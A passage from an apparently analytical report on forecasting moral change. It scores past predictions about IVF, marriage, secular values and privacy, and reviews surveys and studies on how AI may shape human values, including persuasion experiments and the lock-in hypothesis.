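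Ideas about the good life were especially unlikely to influence decisions. In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) discuss technology assessment exercises in which members of the public talked about whether a technology was desirable and what it would mean for a good life. These concerns rarely made it into action plans. Workshops with companies and other organised groups focused mainly on regulation and start-up firms.

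The Union's next programme, Horizon Europe, began in 2021 without a separate section for Science with and for Society, and RRI largely disappeared as a label. Some of its parts survived. Projects must make their publications openly available, universities need a gender equality plan to receive funding, and ethics reviews continue. Officials can check all of these from documents more easily than they can check whether a scientist has become more reflective, which probably helps explain why that aim was mostly not put into practice.

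### Impact statements in AI research

AI researchers have introduced a lighter version of the same idea. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The next year it replaced this requirement with a checklist. The 2025 checklist still included a question about whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification.

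ICML, another large conference, also required an impact statement in 2025, but its instructions supplied a standard sentence for authors who thought none of the consequences of their work needed highlighting. With this option, mathematicians don't have to invent social effects for a theorem, but face recognition researchers can also avoid discussing the effects of their work unless a reviewer objects.

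Authors write conference statements after finishing the research. Stanford University introduced an earlier check, the Ethics and Society Review, which takes place before a project is funded. Applicants to an AI grant scheme had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. They then discussed the statement with a panel from several disciplines, and received no money until they had completed the process. In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who responded said that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and respondents may have rated the process favourably because it controlled their funding.

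The Stanford panel most often raised harms to minorities, the range of people involved in the research, misuse, and whether the data represented everyone. All of these are conflicts with values people hold now. A proposal for a chatbot that keeps elderly people company, for example, would probably prompt questions about privacy and deception. The form wouldn't include a question about whether families might come to think it acceptable to visit less often. A panel could easily add this question, but the applicants, who are mostly computer scientists, would be poorly placed to answer it.

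### Better decisions as the test

Defenders of these programmes say they should not be judged by whether their predictions came true. Guston sees anticipation as building a capacity to respond. In *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), Armin Grunwald describes technology assessment as a response to policymakers and citizens who need guidance when they are uncertain about a technology. He points out that "we don't have any data from the future", so assessors have to rely on models and theories, which can still be useful if they help people choose better.

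A good argument for this view is that decision-makers often need to know only whether a figure is above or below a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that counselling costs $200 for each person who takes a genetic test, and that preventing one case of serious distress is worth $5,000. If counselling always works, it is worth providing whenever more than 4% of those tested would otherwise be seriously distressed. An expert who predicts 20% when the truth is 8% has forecast poorly, but a clinic that relies on the forecast will still be right to provide counselling.

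If the true figure is 1%, however, the clinic is wasting its money, and it won't find out unless somebody measures the distress. Accuracy therefore matters even to people who care only about decisions. ELSI did rather well in this respect, because the genome institute helped to pay for REVEAL, which showed that one of the programme's main concerns was exaggerated. Later REVEAL trials tested shorter counselling. RRI had no equivalent practice of testing its concerns experimentally.

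The defenders' test also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For SPICE, the council's postponement and the panel's reasons are on record, but it is much harder to say what American law would look like if nobody had funded ELSI. Funders could learn more by sending a random half of eligible proposals through a review like Stanford's, then asking independent judges which research teams had made better choices.

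The judges would have to decide what "better" means, and that can change as values change. In 2000 many doctors thought it responsible to keep APOE results from healthy people. A doctor who did the same today might seem paternalistic to a patient who had already ordered a home test. A funder that wants to make decisions people will still approve of in twenty years needs at least a rough forecast of what those people will value.

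## How past predictions of moral change turned out

A funder that wants to know what people will value in twenty years might first ask how earlier such predictions turned out. The answer depends heavily on which predictions one counts and how one scores them, so it helps to decide both before looking at the results.

### A scoring rule

A prediction about morality is worth scoring if it specifies a norm or attitude, a direction of change and a date for the change, and if later evidence exists to compare it with. Strictly requiring a date would rule out nearly all predictions, because writers rarely give one. For predictions without a date, the scores below allow thirty years from publication, which is arbitrary but close to the period many forecasters of the 1960s had in mind.

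A prediction is right if the change had clearly happened by the deadline, and wrong if it hadn't or if opinion moved the other way. It is mixed if an important part came true and another part didn't, and unscorable if it fails any of the four conditions.

The "mixed" category can make a large difference to accuracy scores. Center for Inquiry (1997) reports a comparison of predictions by psychics and experts on many subjects. The best scorer, the anthropologist Ashley Montagu, was right 40% of the time, or 60% with partial hits included. The experts did better than the psychics partly because they made more conservative predictions, and it is easier to be right about a small change than a large one.

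In a 1967 essay for Daedalus, Fred Ikle asked whether anyone can evaluate social predictions. He thought the answer depended on what the predictions were for. In a guessing game, the players care who turns out to be right and hardly mind what the question is. When people use a prediction to guide a decision, the choice of question matters enormously, and a good prediction leads them to a future they like better than the one they would have reached using another prediction.

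Ikle admitted that this second standard is very hard to apply. If you toss a coin to choose between Ford and Chrysler shares, you can look up later which did better. But if you toss it to choose between their cars, you never find out how the other car would have run. Decisions about technology are usually like the choice of car. A country that allowed a fertility treatment in 1978 can't observe what its morals would have been if it had banned the treatment.

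The scoring rule therefore measures only how accurate a prediction was, not how useful it was. A 1967 prediction that people would still dislike tooth decay in 2000 would get full marks, even though it would have told dentists nothing new.

Ikle also distinguished predicting the facts from predicting how people will judge them. A meteorologist can easily say how comfortable you will be at 35 degrees, but not whether Paris will be that hot on a given day next July. A perfume chemist can predict the boiling point of a new compound, but not whether it will smell nice. Many of the predictions below failed because forecasters, like the chemist, could not tell how people would judge the facts.

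### Survivorship and hindsight

The predictions that people remember are a biased sample, a problem known as survivorship bias. Suppose that 100 writers predicted a moral change in 1970 and 20 were right. If later authors quote half of the successful predictions but only one in twenty of the failures, readers will see ten successes and four failures. They will think 71% of the writers were right, when the true figure was 20%.

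Collections of past predictions can also favor spectacular failures, which are fun to read about. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* retells how William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876. It also lists other experts who dismissed the electric light, radio and television. These examples are good evidence that experts can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often.

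Collecting predictions systematically reduces this problem. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, gathered 244 statements about the internet's future from 1993 to 1995 and sorted them by theme. But they had to rely on published ones, especially from the New York Times and Wired. They mention a study in which high school seniors were as good as industry experts and academics at anticipating whether a technology would succeed. Nobody had printed the students' predictions, so a collection of published statements would have missed them.

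Hindsight bias affects anyone who scores old predictions. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, people who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Anyone who reads a 1970 prediction about divorce today also knows the outcome, and will tend to find correct predictions obvious and incorrect ones foolish.

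### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions about the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). According to Book and Frontani, most of them concerned the telephone's availability, possible uses, side effects, and interaction with other technologies, and whether it would serve social goals. Of these topics, only side effects and social goals leave much room for predictions about morality.

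Some journalists and reformers expected the telephone to defeat crime, though the police and the telephone companies apparently didn't. This prediction can't be scored here because it is about what people do, not what they think is right. It would have scored badly anyway, because between 1960 and 1976 the share of American homes with a telephone rose from under 80% to over 90%, while the recorded rate of violent crime nearly tripled.

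Other people hoped for peace. *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* (Prusak, 2013) recounts that John Carty, an engineer at the telephone company AT&T, imagined a world telephone system that would join all peoples into "one brotherhood". Brotherhood is an attitude, but a very vague one, and no pollster measured it in 1910. The two world wars that followed don't prove Carty wrong, because they can't show whether people felt more or less sympathy for foreigners than they would have without telephones.

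In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, asked its members whether the telephone broke up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. This question came much closer to addressing a norm. The sociologist Claude Fischer later studied how Americans had used the telephone and concluded that it mostly supported their existing ways of life. The organisation had only asked a question, so there is no forecast to score.

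Some Old Order Amish leaders in Pennsylvania feared what the telephone would do to their communities, and around 1910 they banned it from the home. If face-to-face visiting has remained stronger among the Amish than among their neighbours, this could be because the fear was justified and the ban worked, or because the Amish differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

Early forecasters also struggled to foresee how people would use the telephone. American Heritage describes a telephone newspaper in Hungary, founded in 1893, which gave more than six thousand subscribers news, stock prices, concerts and lectures by phone. A moralist who studied it might have worried that people would stay at home to be entertained, which would have been a reasonable concern about radio and television but not about the telephone.

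Pool advised against judging these forecasters too harshly. He wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," since the telephone's effects on society are difficult to identify even with hindsight.

### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) offers much better evidence because it has a clear starting date and pollsters asked about it early. The first "test-tube baby", Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978.

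In 1966, when donor insemination was the controversial practice, the American fertility doctors Sophia Kleegman and Sherwin Kaufman described how people react to new ways of having children. They wrote that the first response was always "horrified negation". Then the horror faded, people became curious, and finally there was "a very slow but steady acceptance".

James Watson, who later launched the ELSI programme, expected a much worse reaction. In 1974 he warned that if doctors succeeded in transferring an embryo to a woman, "all hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world".

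The polls support the two doctors. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought IVF was against God's will. In August 1978, a few weeks after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found that 60% favoured it for couples who couldn't otherwise have children, and 53% said they would be willing to use it themselves. By 2024, 82% considered it morally acceptable. The questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

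Watson was therefore wrong about the public, at least in the United States. He was less wrong about institutions, since the Vatican rejected IVF in 1987 and the American government declined to fund research on it. Kleegman and Kaufman correctly predicted the direction of change, but it happened faster than they expected. Opinion seems to have gone from disapproval to majority support in nine years or less.

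In the early 1970s, the bioethicist Leon Kass predicted that each new step in making babies in the laboratory would have a humane reason behind it, and that each would set a precedent for the next, morally as well as technically. He worried about where this would end, and cloning was one of his examples.

Several of the later steps followed. Doctors began testing embryos for genetic disease around 1990, and scientists derived stem cells from human embryos in 1998. In 2002, 52% of Americans told Gallup that medical research using such cells was morally acceptable. But only 7% had said the same about cloning humans in 2001, and the figure has stayed low since. Kass was partly right, because acceptance did spread beyond helping infertile couples, but it has not extended to human cloning, the practice he feared most.

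The public reaction to IVF depended heavily on Louise Brown's health. One of Kass's main objections was that nobody could know whether the children would be damaged. If Louise Brown had been born with severe disabilities, the Gallup poll might well have supported Watson. The opponents' mistake was therefore partly medical, since they were unsure about the facts and also misjudged what people would think of those facts.

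### Marriage and parenthood in *Future Shock*

In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler made several bold predictions about the family. He asked readers to treat every "will" as "probably" and to take dates "with a grain of judgment". He also thought it more important for a book about the future to be imaginative than completely right. These caveats are reasonable, but they make his predictions hard to prove wrong. He opens the book by referring to the three decades before the twenty-first century, so 2000 is a fair deadline.

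Alvin Toffler's best-known prediction about moral change was that couples would marry knowing that the relationship probably wouldn't last, and that a series of marriages would become "the mainstream marriage pattern of tomorrow". At first he seemed to be right. The American divorce rate rose from 3.5 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 5.3 in 1981. But it had fallen to 4.0 by 2000 and was about 2.4 in 2022.

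Americans did become more accepting of divorce. Gallup found that 59% considered it morally acceptable in 2001 and 81% in 2022. Remarriage also became more common. In 2013, 23% of married people had been married before, up from 13% in 1960, according to the Pew Research Center. But serial marriage was still far from the norm, and couples who promise to stay together for life generally seem to mean it. Toffler correctly expected people to tolerate the end of a marriage but wrongly expected them to plan for it.

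He also suggested that as homosexuality became more acceptable, there might be families based on homosexual "marriages" in which the couple adopted children. This prediction was right. The 2000 census counted nearly 600,000 households headed by same-sex couples, and more than a quarter of them included children. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said homosexual relations were always wrong fell from about seven in ten in 1973 to under six in ten in 2000.

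But that share had first risen to more than 75% in the early 1990s. Someone scoring Toffler's predictions in 1991 would have said he was wrong about homosexuality, and someone scoring them in 1981 would probably have said he was right about temporary marriage, but both verdicts look different now.

His third idea was the "pro-parent". Biological parents who lacked the time or skill to raise their children would hand them over to professional families paid to raise them. This prediction was wrong. In 2020 about 4% of American children lived with neither parent, compared with about 3% in the late 1960s, and most of these lived with grandparents or other relatives. Parents now pay for a great deal of childcare, but their children still live with them.

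### Kahn and Wiener on secular values

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener are best remembered for predicting a hundred technical innovations by the year 2000, but they also predicted changes in values. They listed thirteen long-term trends in Western society that they thought very likely to continue for at least 33 years. The first was towards "increasingly Sensate" cultures. They borrowed "Sensate" from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin and explained it with a list of adjectives that included secular, humanistic, pragmatic and hedonistic.

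In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected affluent countries to become "postindustrial" societies, where most people would work in services and everyone would have a guaranteed minimum income. They thought "work-oriented, achievement-oriented, advancement-oriented values" would erode there, and secular and "perhaps self-indulgent" standards would become central.

The secular part of the prediction came true slowly. According to the General Social Survey, the share of Americans with no religion rose from about 5% in 1972 to 14% in 2000, with most of the increase in the 1990s. The hedonistic part came true for attitudes toward premarital sex but not adultery. The share of Americans who thought sex before marriage was not wrong at all rose from about 29% in the early 1970s to 42% in the 1990s, but the share who thought adultery was always wrong also rose, from about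 70% in 1973 to nearly 80% in 2000.

The prediction about work looks wrong, at least for the United States. In the same survey, about seven in ten workers said in both 1973 and the late 1990s that they would keep working if they had enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. Many western Europeans did cut their working hours sharply over this period, but hours depend on laws and taxes as well as values, so this is only weak support for Kahn and Wiener.

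They also hedged, describing the future of the Sensate trend over the same 33 years as "an open question" two pages after calling the trends very likely to continue. By 1972, according to Westinghouse's digest of forecasts, Kahn expected a return to traditional values. Under the scoring rule, each prediction is judged separately. Otherwise, a generous scorer could use the prediction that the trends would continue to explain the decline of religion, and the prediction of a return to traditional values to explain the rise of the religious right.

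### The end of privacy

In 1968 Pool wrote about what computers would be able to do by 2018. Using Data's *We'd have come up with the answers* (2019) quotes his example of a researcher at a console who combines store, school and social security records to find out what people of low intelligence with an unemployed relative are buying. Pool was confident that the researcher would have the technology. He also asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer. He therefore made no prediction about values that can be scored, though he saw that the legal question was harder than the technical one.

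In January 1999 Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, told reporters, "You have zero privacy anyway. Get over it." He was literally describing the present and telling people to accept it, but people have generally taken him to mean that the public would stop caring about privacy. That is a prediction about values, and it can be checked against what happened.

Americans have so far remained concerned about their privacy. In 2023, 81% told Pew that they were concerned about how companies used the data they collected, up slightly from 79% in 2019. Concern about the government's use of data rose from 64% to 71% over the same period. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in 2018, the year Pool wrote about, and gave people new legal rights over their records.

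Most people still accept the terms and hand over their data, which is a fair point in McNealy's defense, since telling a pollster you are concerned takes no effort. But people may hand over data because they see no alternative. In Pew's 2019 survey, 62% thought it was impossible to get through daily life without companies collecting data about them. The polls don't show that Americans value privacy more than they did in 1999, since concern also rises when a value is under threat, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that privacy has stopped mattering. The prediction is wrong so far, with about two years left before its thirty-year deadline.

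McNealy made the same mistake as the perfume chemist. He was largely right about how much companies would be able to find out, but he misjudged how people would feel about it.

### The verdicts

| Prediction | Direction | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The telephone will defeat crime | No norm named | None given | Unscorable |
| The telephone will unite all peoples in brotherhood | Too vague to measure | None given | Unscorable |
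| People will slowly accept new ways of having children (Kleegman and Kaufman, 1966) | Right | Much faster than predicted | Mixed |
| Successful embryo transfer will cause moral uproar (Watson, 1974) | Wrong | Majority support within weeks of the first birth | Wrong |
| Accepting IVF will lead to acceptance of further steps, as far as cloning (Kass, early 1970s) | Right for embryo research, wrong for cloning | Within thirty years | Mixed |
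| Temporary marriage will become the norm (Toffler, 1970) | Right about tolerance of divorce, wrong about the ideal of marriage | Looked right in 1981 | Mixed |
| Same-sex couples will raise children (Toffler, 1970) | Right | Looked doubtful in 1991 | Right |
| Professional parents will raise other people's children (Toffler, 1970) | Wrong | Not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Secular and hedonistic values will grow (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | Right about religion, wrong about adultery | Mostly in the 1990s | Mixed |
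| Values centred on work will erode (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) | Little change in the United States | Not by 2000 | Wrong |
| People will stop caring about privacy (McNealy, 1999) | Wrong | Deadline 2029 | Wrong so far |

Of the eleven predictions, one was right, four were mixed, four were wrong and two can't be scored. These numbers can't be turned into a success rate. Even if the nine scorable predictions were a random sample, one clear success in nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 48%. They are far from a random sample, because all of them are famous, several for being impressive or ridiculous, and almost all come from Americans. Other scorers might also disagree about some of the mixed verdicts.

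With that warning, the forecasters did better on direction than on timing. Five of the nine got at least part of the direction right, but hardly any of the changes arrived at a steady pace. Opinion on IVF moved very quickly after a healthy baby was born, while opinion on homosexuality moved the wrong way for almost twenty years before it turned. If this is typical, a forecaster should be much less confident about the year of a change than about its direction.

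Forecasters also tended to expect technology to cause moral change. This worked fairly well for IVF, where the technology itself gave people a reason to change their minds, but less well for the family, because the acceptance of same-sex parents owed a great deal to a political movement that had barely begun when Toffler was writing. Kahn and Wiener deliberately left "mass movements" out of their main projection because they wanted it to contain no surprises. In the same issue of Daedalus, the sociologist Daniel Bell did better by treating the spread of privileges from the few to the many as a separate source of change, and one of the most powerful in American life. He didn't say which groups would benefit next, so his claim can't be scored, but it describes much of what followed.

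The historian Jill Lepore similarly found that most of the machines that people in 1968 predicted for 2018 had been invented, but that most of them had consequences "wildly different" from those they expected (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?*, 2018).

The largest errors may be missing from the table because nobody made a prediction that could be scored. *Asking the wrong questions* (Evans, 2017) describes a man who foresaw many of today's technologies but couldn't understand, in the 1950s, why his daughter wanted a job. Evans adds that old science fiction is full of rocket ships whose pilots are all men. In a real example from Bell's essay, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a women's political club that housewives would probably have a robot maid with several arms by 2000. He expected household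 technology to change but not the housewife's role. The share of American women in the labour force rose from 41% in 1967 to 60% in 2000.

Ikle noticed that everyone in 1967 was predicting exploits in space, and asked whether people in 2000 might give a new one as little attention as his contemporaries gave a new dam in Oklahoma. His method was to take something everyone considered important and imagine that the next generation found it dull. The reverse might have helped Seaborg, who could have taken something everyone considered settled and imagined that the next generation found it outrageous.

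### Guesses and methods

All of these predictions were judgements by one or two authors. Kahn and Wiener came closest to using a method, because they extended long-term trends and then considered variations, but they chose the trends themselves. The table therefore provides evidence about informed guesses, but very little about whether the formal methods work.

Few of the formal methods have produced a prediction that could go in such a table. Ethical checklists don't forecast values, and NEST-ethics predicts which arguments people will make but not who will win them. Most items on Rescher's list for 2000 are too vague to score, and the period covered by the techno-ethical scenario, 2010 to 2030, won't end for several years. The REVEAL trial did test a prediction about genetic testing, but that prediction was about distress, not a change in values.

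The main exception is the set of survey-based forecasts by Strimling and his colleagues, which got the direction right about two-thirds of the time. It would be unfair to compare them with Toffler's forecast, the one clear success in the table, because they covered only three years and used questions that pollsters had already asked many times, whereas Toffler was trying to imagine families that hardly existed. A fair comparison would give both kinds of forecaster the same questions over the same thirty years.

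## Forecasts of how advanced AI could change human values

Most of the famous predictions about technology and morality each came from one or two authors. For AI, researchers have asked hundreds of experts how people will change. They have also begun to track public opinion on the moral standing of AI systems, so some forecasts can now be checked.

### Elon University's experts

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed technology experts for its report *Being Human in 2035*. The 301 experts who answered at least part of the questionnaire predicted how AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035, compared with the time before people used advanced AI tools. The table shows the traits closest to values, plus curiosity, the trait the experts were most hopeful about. The figures come from the center's *Graphic* (2025).

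| Trait | More negative change | More positive change | About equal | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 23% | 5% |

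These answers are hard to use as value forecasts because most of the traits are abilities rather than values, and because calling a change "negative" mixes a prediction with a judgement. Two experts who both expect people to lose faith in traditional norms will give opposite answers if one welcomes the change and the other regrets it.

One question did cover what people value, but together with how they act, live and see themselves. Half of the experts expected changes for better and worse about equally, 23% expected changes mostly for the worse, 16% expected changes mostly for the better, and 6% expected little or no change. An expert who thought AI would transform daily life but not change values could have given any of the first three answers.

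In July 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked American adults about the twelve traits. The sample was 1,005 people, according to The Center Square. The centre's *Poll* (2025) found that more people expected harm than benefit on every trait. For social and emotional intelligence, 55% expected harm and 9% expected benefit.

The centre's next expert study, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), is based on responses from 386 of the more than 4,000 experts invited. Of those who responded, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years. 56% thought that much more advanced AI would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and 45% thought people would cope with this only a little or not at all.

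Some of the essays make bolder claims about values. The forecaster Paul Saffo expects the company of AI to be so tempting that people give up solitude and realise too late that they needed it. The futurist John Smart expects AI systems to claim to be conscious and people to grant them rights. The published extracts give no date for either prediction, so neither can be scored.

Anderson and Rainie say that their sample is nonrandom and the exercise unscientific. People who think AI will change little have less reason to write an essay about it. Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a comparable Pew survey from 2025, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public.

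### Experts on digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes much closer to forecasting values. It defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, such as feeling pain. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 20% chance that somebody would create a digital mind by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

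The participants were then told to assume that the first digital mind would arrive by 2040. About 50 of them forecast what citizens would think ten years after that.

| Forecast | Median | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 27.5 points |
| Share who want them to have basic protection from harm | 50% | 33.5 points |
| Share who want them to have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% | 25 points |
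| Chance that their rights become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 58.8 points |

Participants who expected wide support pointed out that digital minds, unlike animals, could argue for themselves in human language, and that some people would love them. They also suggested that richer societies might find it easier to be generous. Those who expected less support thought that people would have an economic interest in denying rights to machines that work for them, and that companies would train the machines not to ask for rights.

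Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and professional contacts, and warn that they probably overrepresented people who find digital minds plausible or important. The direction in which this biased the forecasts of public opinion is less obvious. Researchers on digital minds had the lowest median forecast for public belief, at 55%, compared with 66% among the philosophers and other academics. Their forecast may be lower because people who care about a neglected cause expect the public to keep neglecting it.

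Scoring is also a problem, because nobody has a reliable test for subjective experience in a machine, so nobody will know when the ten years have begun. Scoring would be easier if the ten years began with an event that everyone can observe, such as the first survey in which most consciousness researchers say that a digital mind exists.

### Checking forecasts against the AIMS surveys

Forecasts of how people will answer existing survey questions avoid this difficulty. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit, has polled American adults about AI since 2021 in its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, with particular attention to sentient AI, meaning systems that can have experiences.

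The first wave reached 1,232 people in late 2021. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat 2022) describes two sets of forecasts of the results. Before collecting any data, the institute's own researchers forecast 77 results, giving for each a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing it. If they had been well calibrated, about 62 results would have fallen within the ranges, but only 53 did. They guessed too low on 18 items and too high on six.

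In March 2022, before the institute published the data, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted five of the results. Between 30 and 47 people forecast each one.

| Statement or question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robots or AIs could ever be sentient | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| Support for a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Support for legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 37.2% |
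| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 3.7% | 30.3% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% |

The forecasts were off by about 18 points on average. Part of the error arose because, on every question but the first, the institute left out people with no opinion. Including them would lower support for legal rights to about 32%, still more than twice the forecast. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, particularly on subjects they have never thought about. This may be why 30% called robot welfare one of the most important issues in the world, a share that seems too high to reflect real concern.

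These forecasters only had to predict what people already thought, not how their values would change. Strimling and his colleagues made much smaller errors in their forecasts for 2021, but they could start from the previous survey result. So forecasting moral opinion about AI first requires a good baseline, and expert intuition is a poor substitute for one.

The later waves begin to show a trend. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Moral concern for AI also rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). But about 35% of people thought sentient AI was possible in both 2021 and 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release, and the share who thought it already existed went from 18% to 17%.

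The measured trend depends on how researchers recruit people. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,099 people from their usual panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that many academics use to find participants. Support for the ban was 66% in the usual sample and 57% on Prolific. This nine-point gap is larger than the rise since 2021, so switching to Prolific could have hidden the rise.

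The AIMS results also give a reason to doubt the forecasts for digital minds. In 2023, 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, while the experts' median forecast for civil rights, after such a system exists, was 30%. However, the questions were worded differently, and legal rights could mean much less than self-ownership. The experts may also be right that support will fall once such systems exist and granting them rights means giving something up.

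### AI as a source of arguments

Unlike the contraceptive pill or camera glasses, AI can take part in moral debates, including those about itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

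The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier large experiments that fit this explanation, in which the amount of factual detail mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the listener. Another study it cites found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, so the importance of tailoring is still unsettled.

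This is a particular problem for moral argument theory, whose forecasts rely on how fast opinion moved between the 1970s and 2018, when people heard arguments from friends, newspapers and television. If AI doubles the number of arguments people hear, opinions might change twice as fast. Where the published formula predicts that support for an opinion will rise from 50% to 62% in ten years, support would instead reach 72%.

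Change won't necessarily speed up. The theory assumes that people hear arguments for opinions they don't hold. Someone who asks a chatbot only for arguments to use against a relative will hear fewer of these than someone who has to listen to that relative. The experiments measured how persuasive AI is when people talk to it, but a forecaster also needs to know what people choose to talk to it about, and whether they still hold the new opinion a year later.

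NEST-ethics has a related weakness, because its catalogue consists of arguments people have already used. An AI system trained on human writing will mostly repeat those arguments, but if it can produce hundreds a minute, it may also find a new one that persuades people. It could then repeat that argument to millions of people before any analyst adds it to the catalogue.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

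AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and his colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two larger experiments on societal issues, with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias made no clear difference. The information in the suggestions couldn't fully explain the effect, which suggests that the process differed from the one in the persuasion experiments, perhaps because people came to believe what they were writing.

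Researchers who study values through text therefore cannot be as sure that it expresses the writer's own views. Kudina and Verbeek could assume this of comments about Google Glass, but a comment about Meta's glasses in 2026 may partly express an idea of privacy that came from a language model's suggestion, which the writer accepted because it was quicker than typing. The same problem affects topic models of recent literature on a larger scale.

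Language models also affect expert surveys. Of the 197 essay writers who told Anderson and Rainie how they had worked, 19% had used a language model somewhat and 7% said it had made a significant difference. In a Delphi study, this could produce false agreement, because experts who answer separately but consult the same chatbot are not independent. Organisers could at least ask experts for a first estimate before they use a chatbot.

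### The lock-in hypothesis

If people learn opinions from AI, and companies train AI on what people write, the same opinions could keep passing between people and AI. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this could entrench existing beliefs and values until the alternatives become marginal or disappear.

Suppose many users tell a chatbot that it is rude to wear recording glasses in a café. The company trains the next version on their conversations, and the new version tells everyone that wearing the glasses is rude. Users are hearing their own opinion repeated, but they take it as independent confirmation. They become more confident, and the following version learns from that confidence.

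Qiu and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps receiving new, slightly inaccurate measurements of it. The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. They prove that the group never settles on the truth if

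(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence is multiplied on each round trip from the users to the AI. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so repeated opinions lose influence and new measurements correct them. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so the group counts its early evidence four times over on each trip and new evidence can't outweigh it.

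Qiu and colleagues note that a real chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically meet the condition for lock-in, because people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. They also acknowledge forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

The model also deals with a factual question, which has a true answer that users can measure, and lock-in means settling confidently on a wrong one. Many people doubt that moral questions have answers of this kind, and even those who don't would struggle to say what the measurements are. Experience is probably the nearest equivalent. A café owner may change her mind about the glasses after a year of serving people who wear them, regardless of what the chatbot tells her.

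Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with different opinions. Over many rounds, these agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which based its view on theirs. On all four topics, including whether population decline would be good for future generations, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the process can happen, but not that people would behave the same way. The agents were told to trust the authority and had no friends to consult and no new evidence, and copies of one model may agree more readily than a hundred people would.

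The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were.

- **Trend over the year:** Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.
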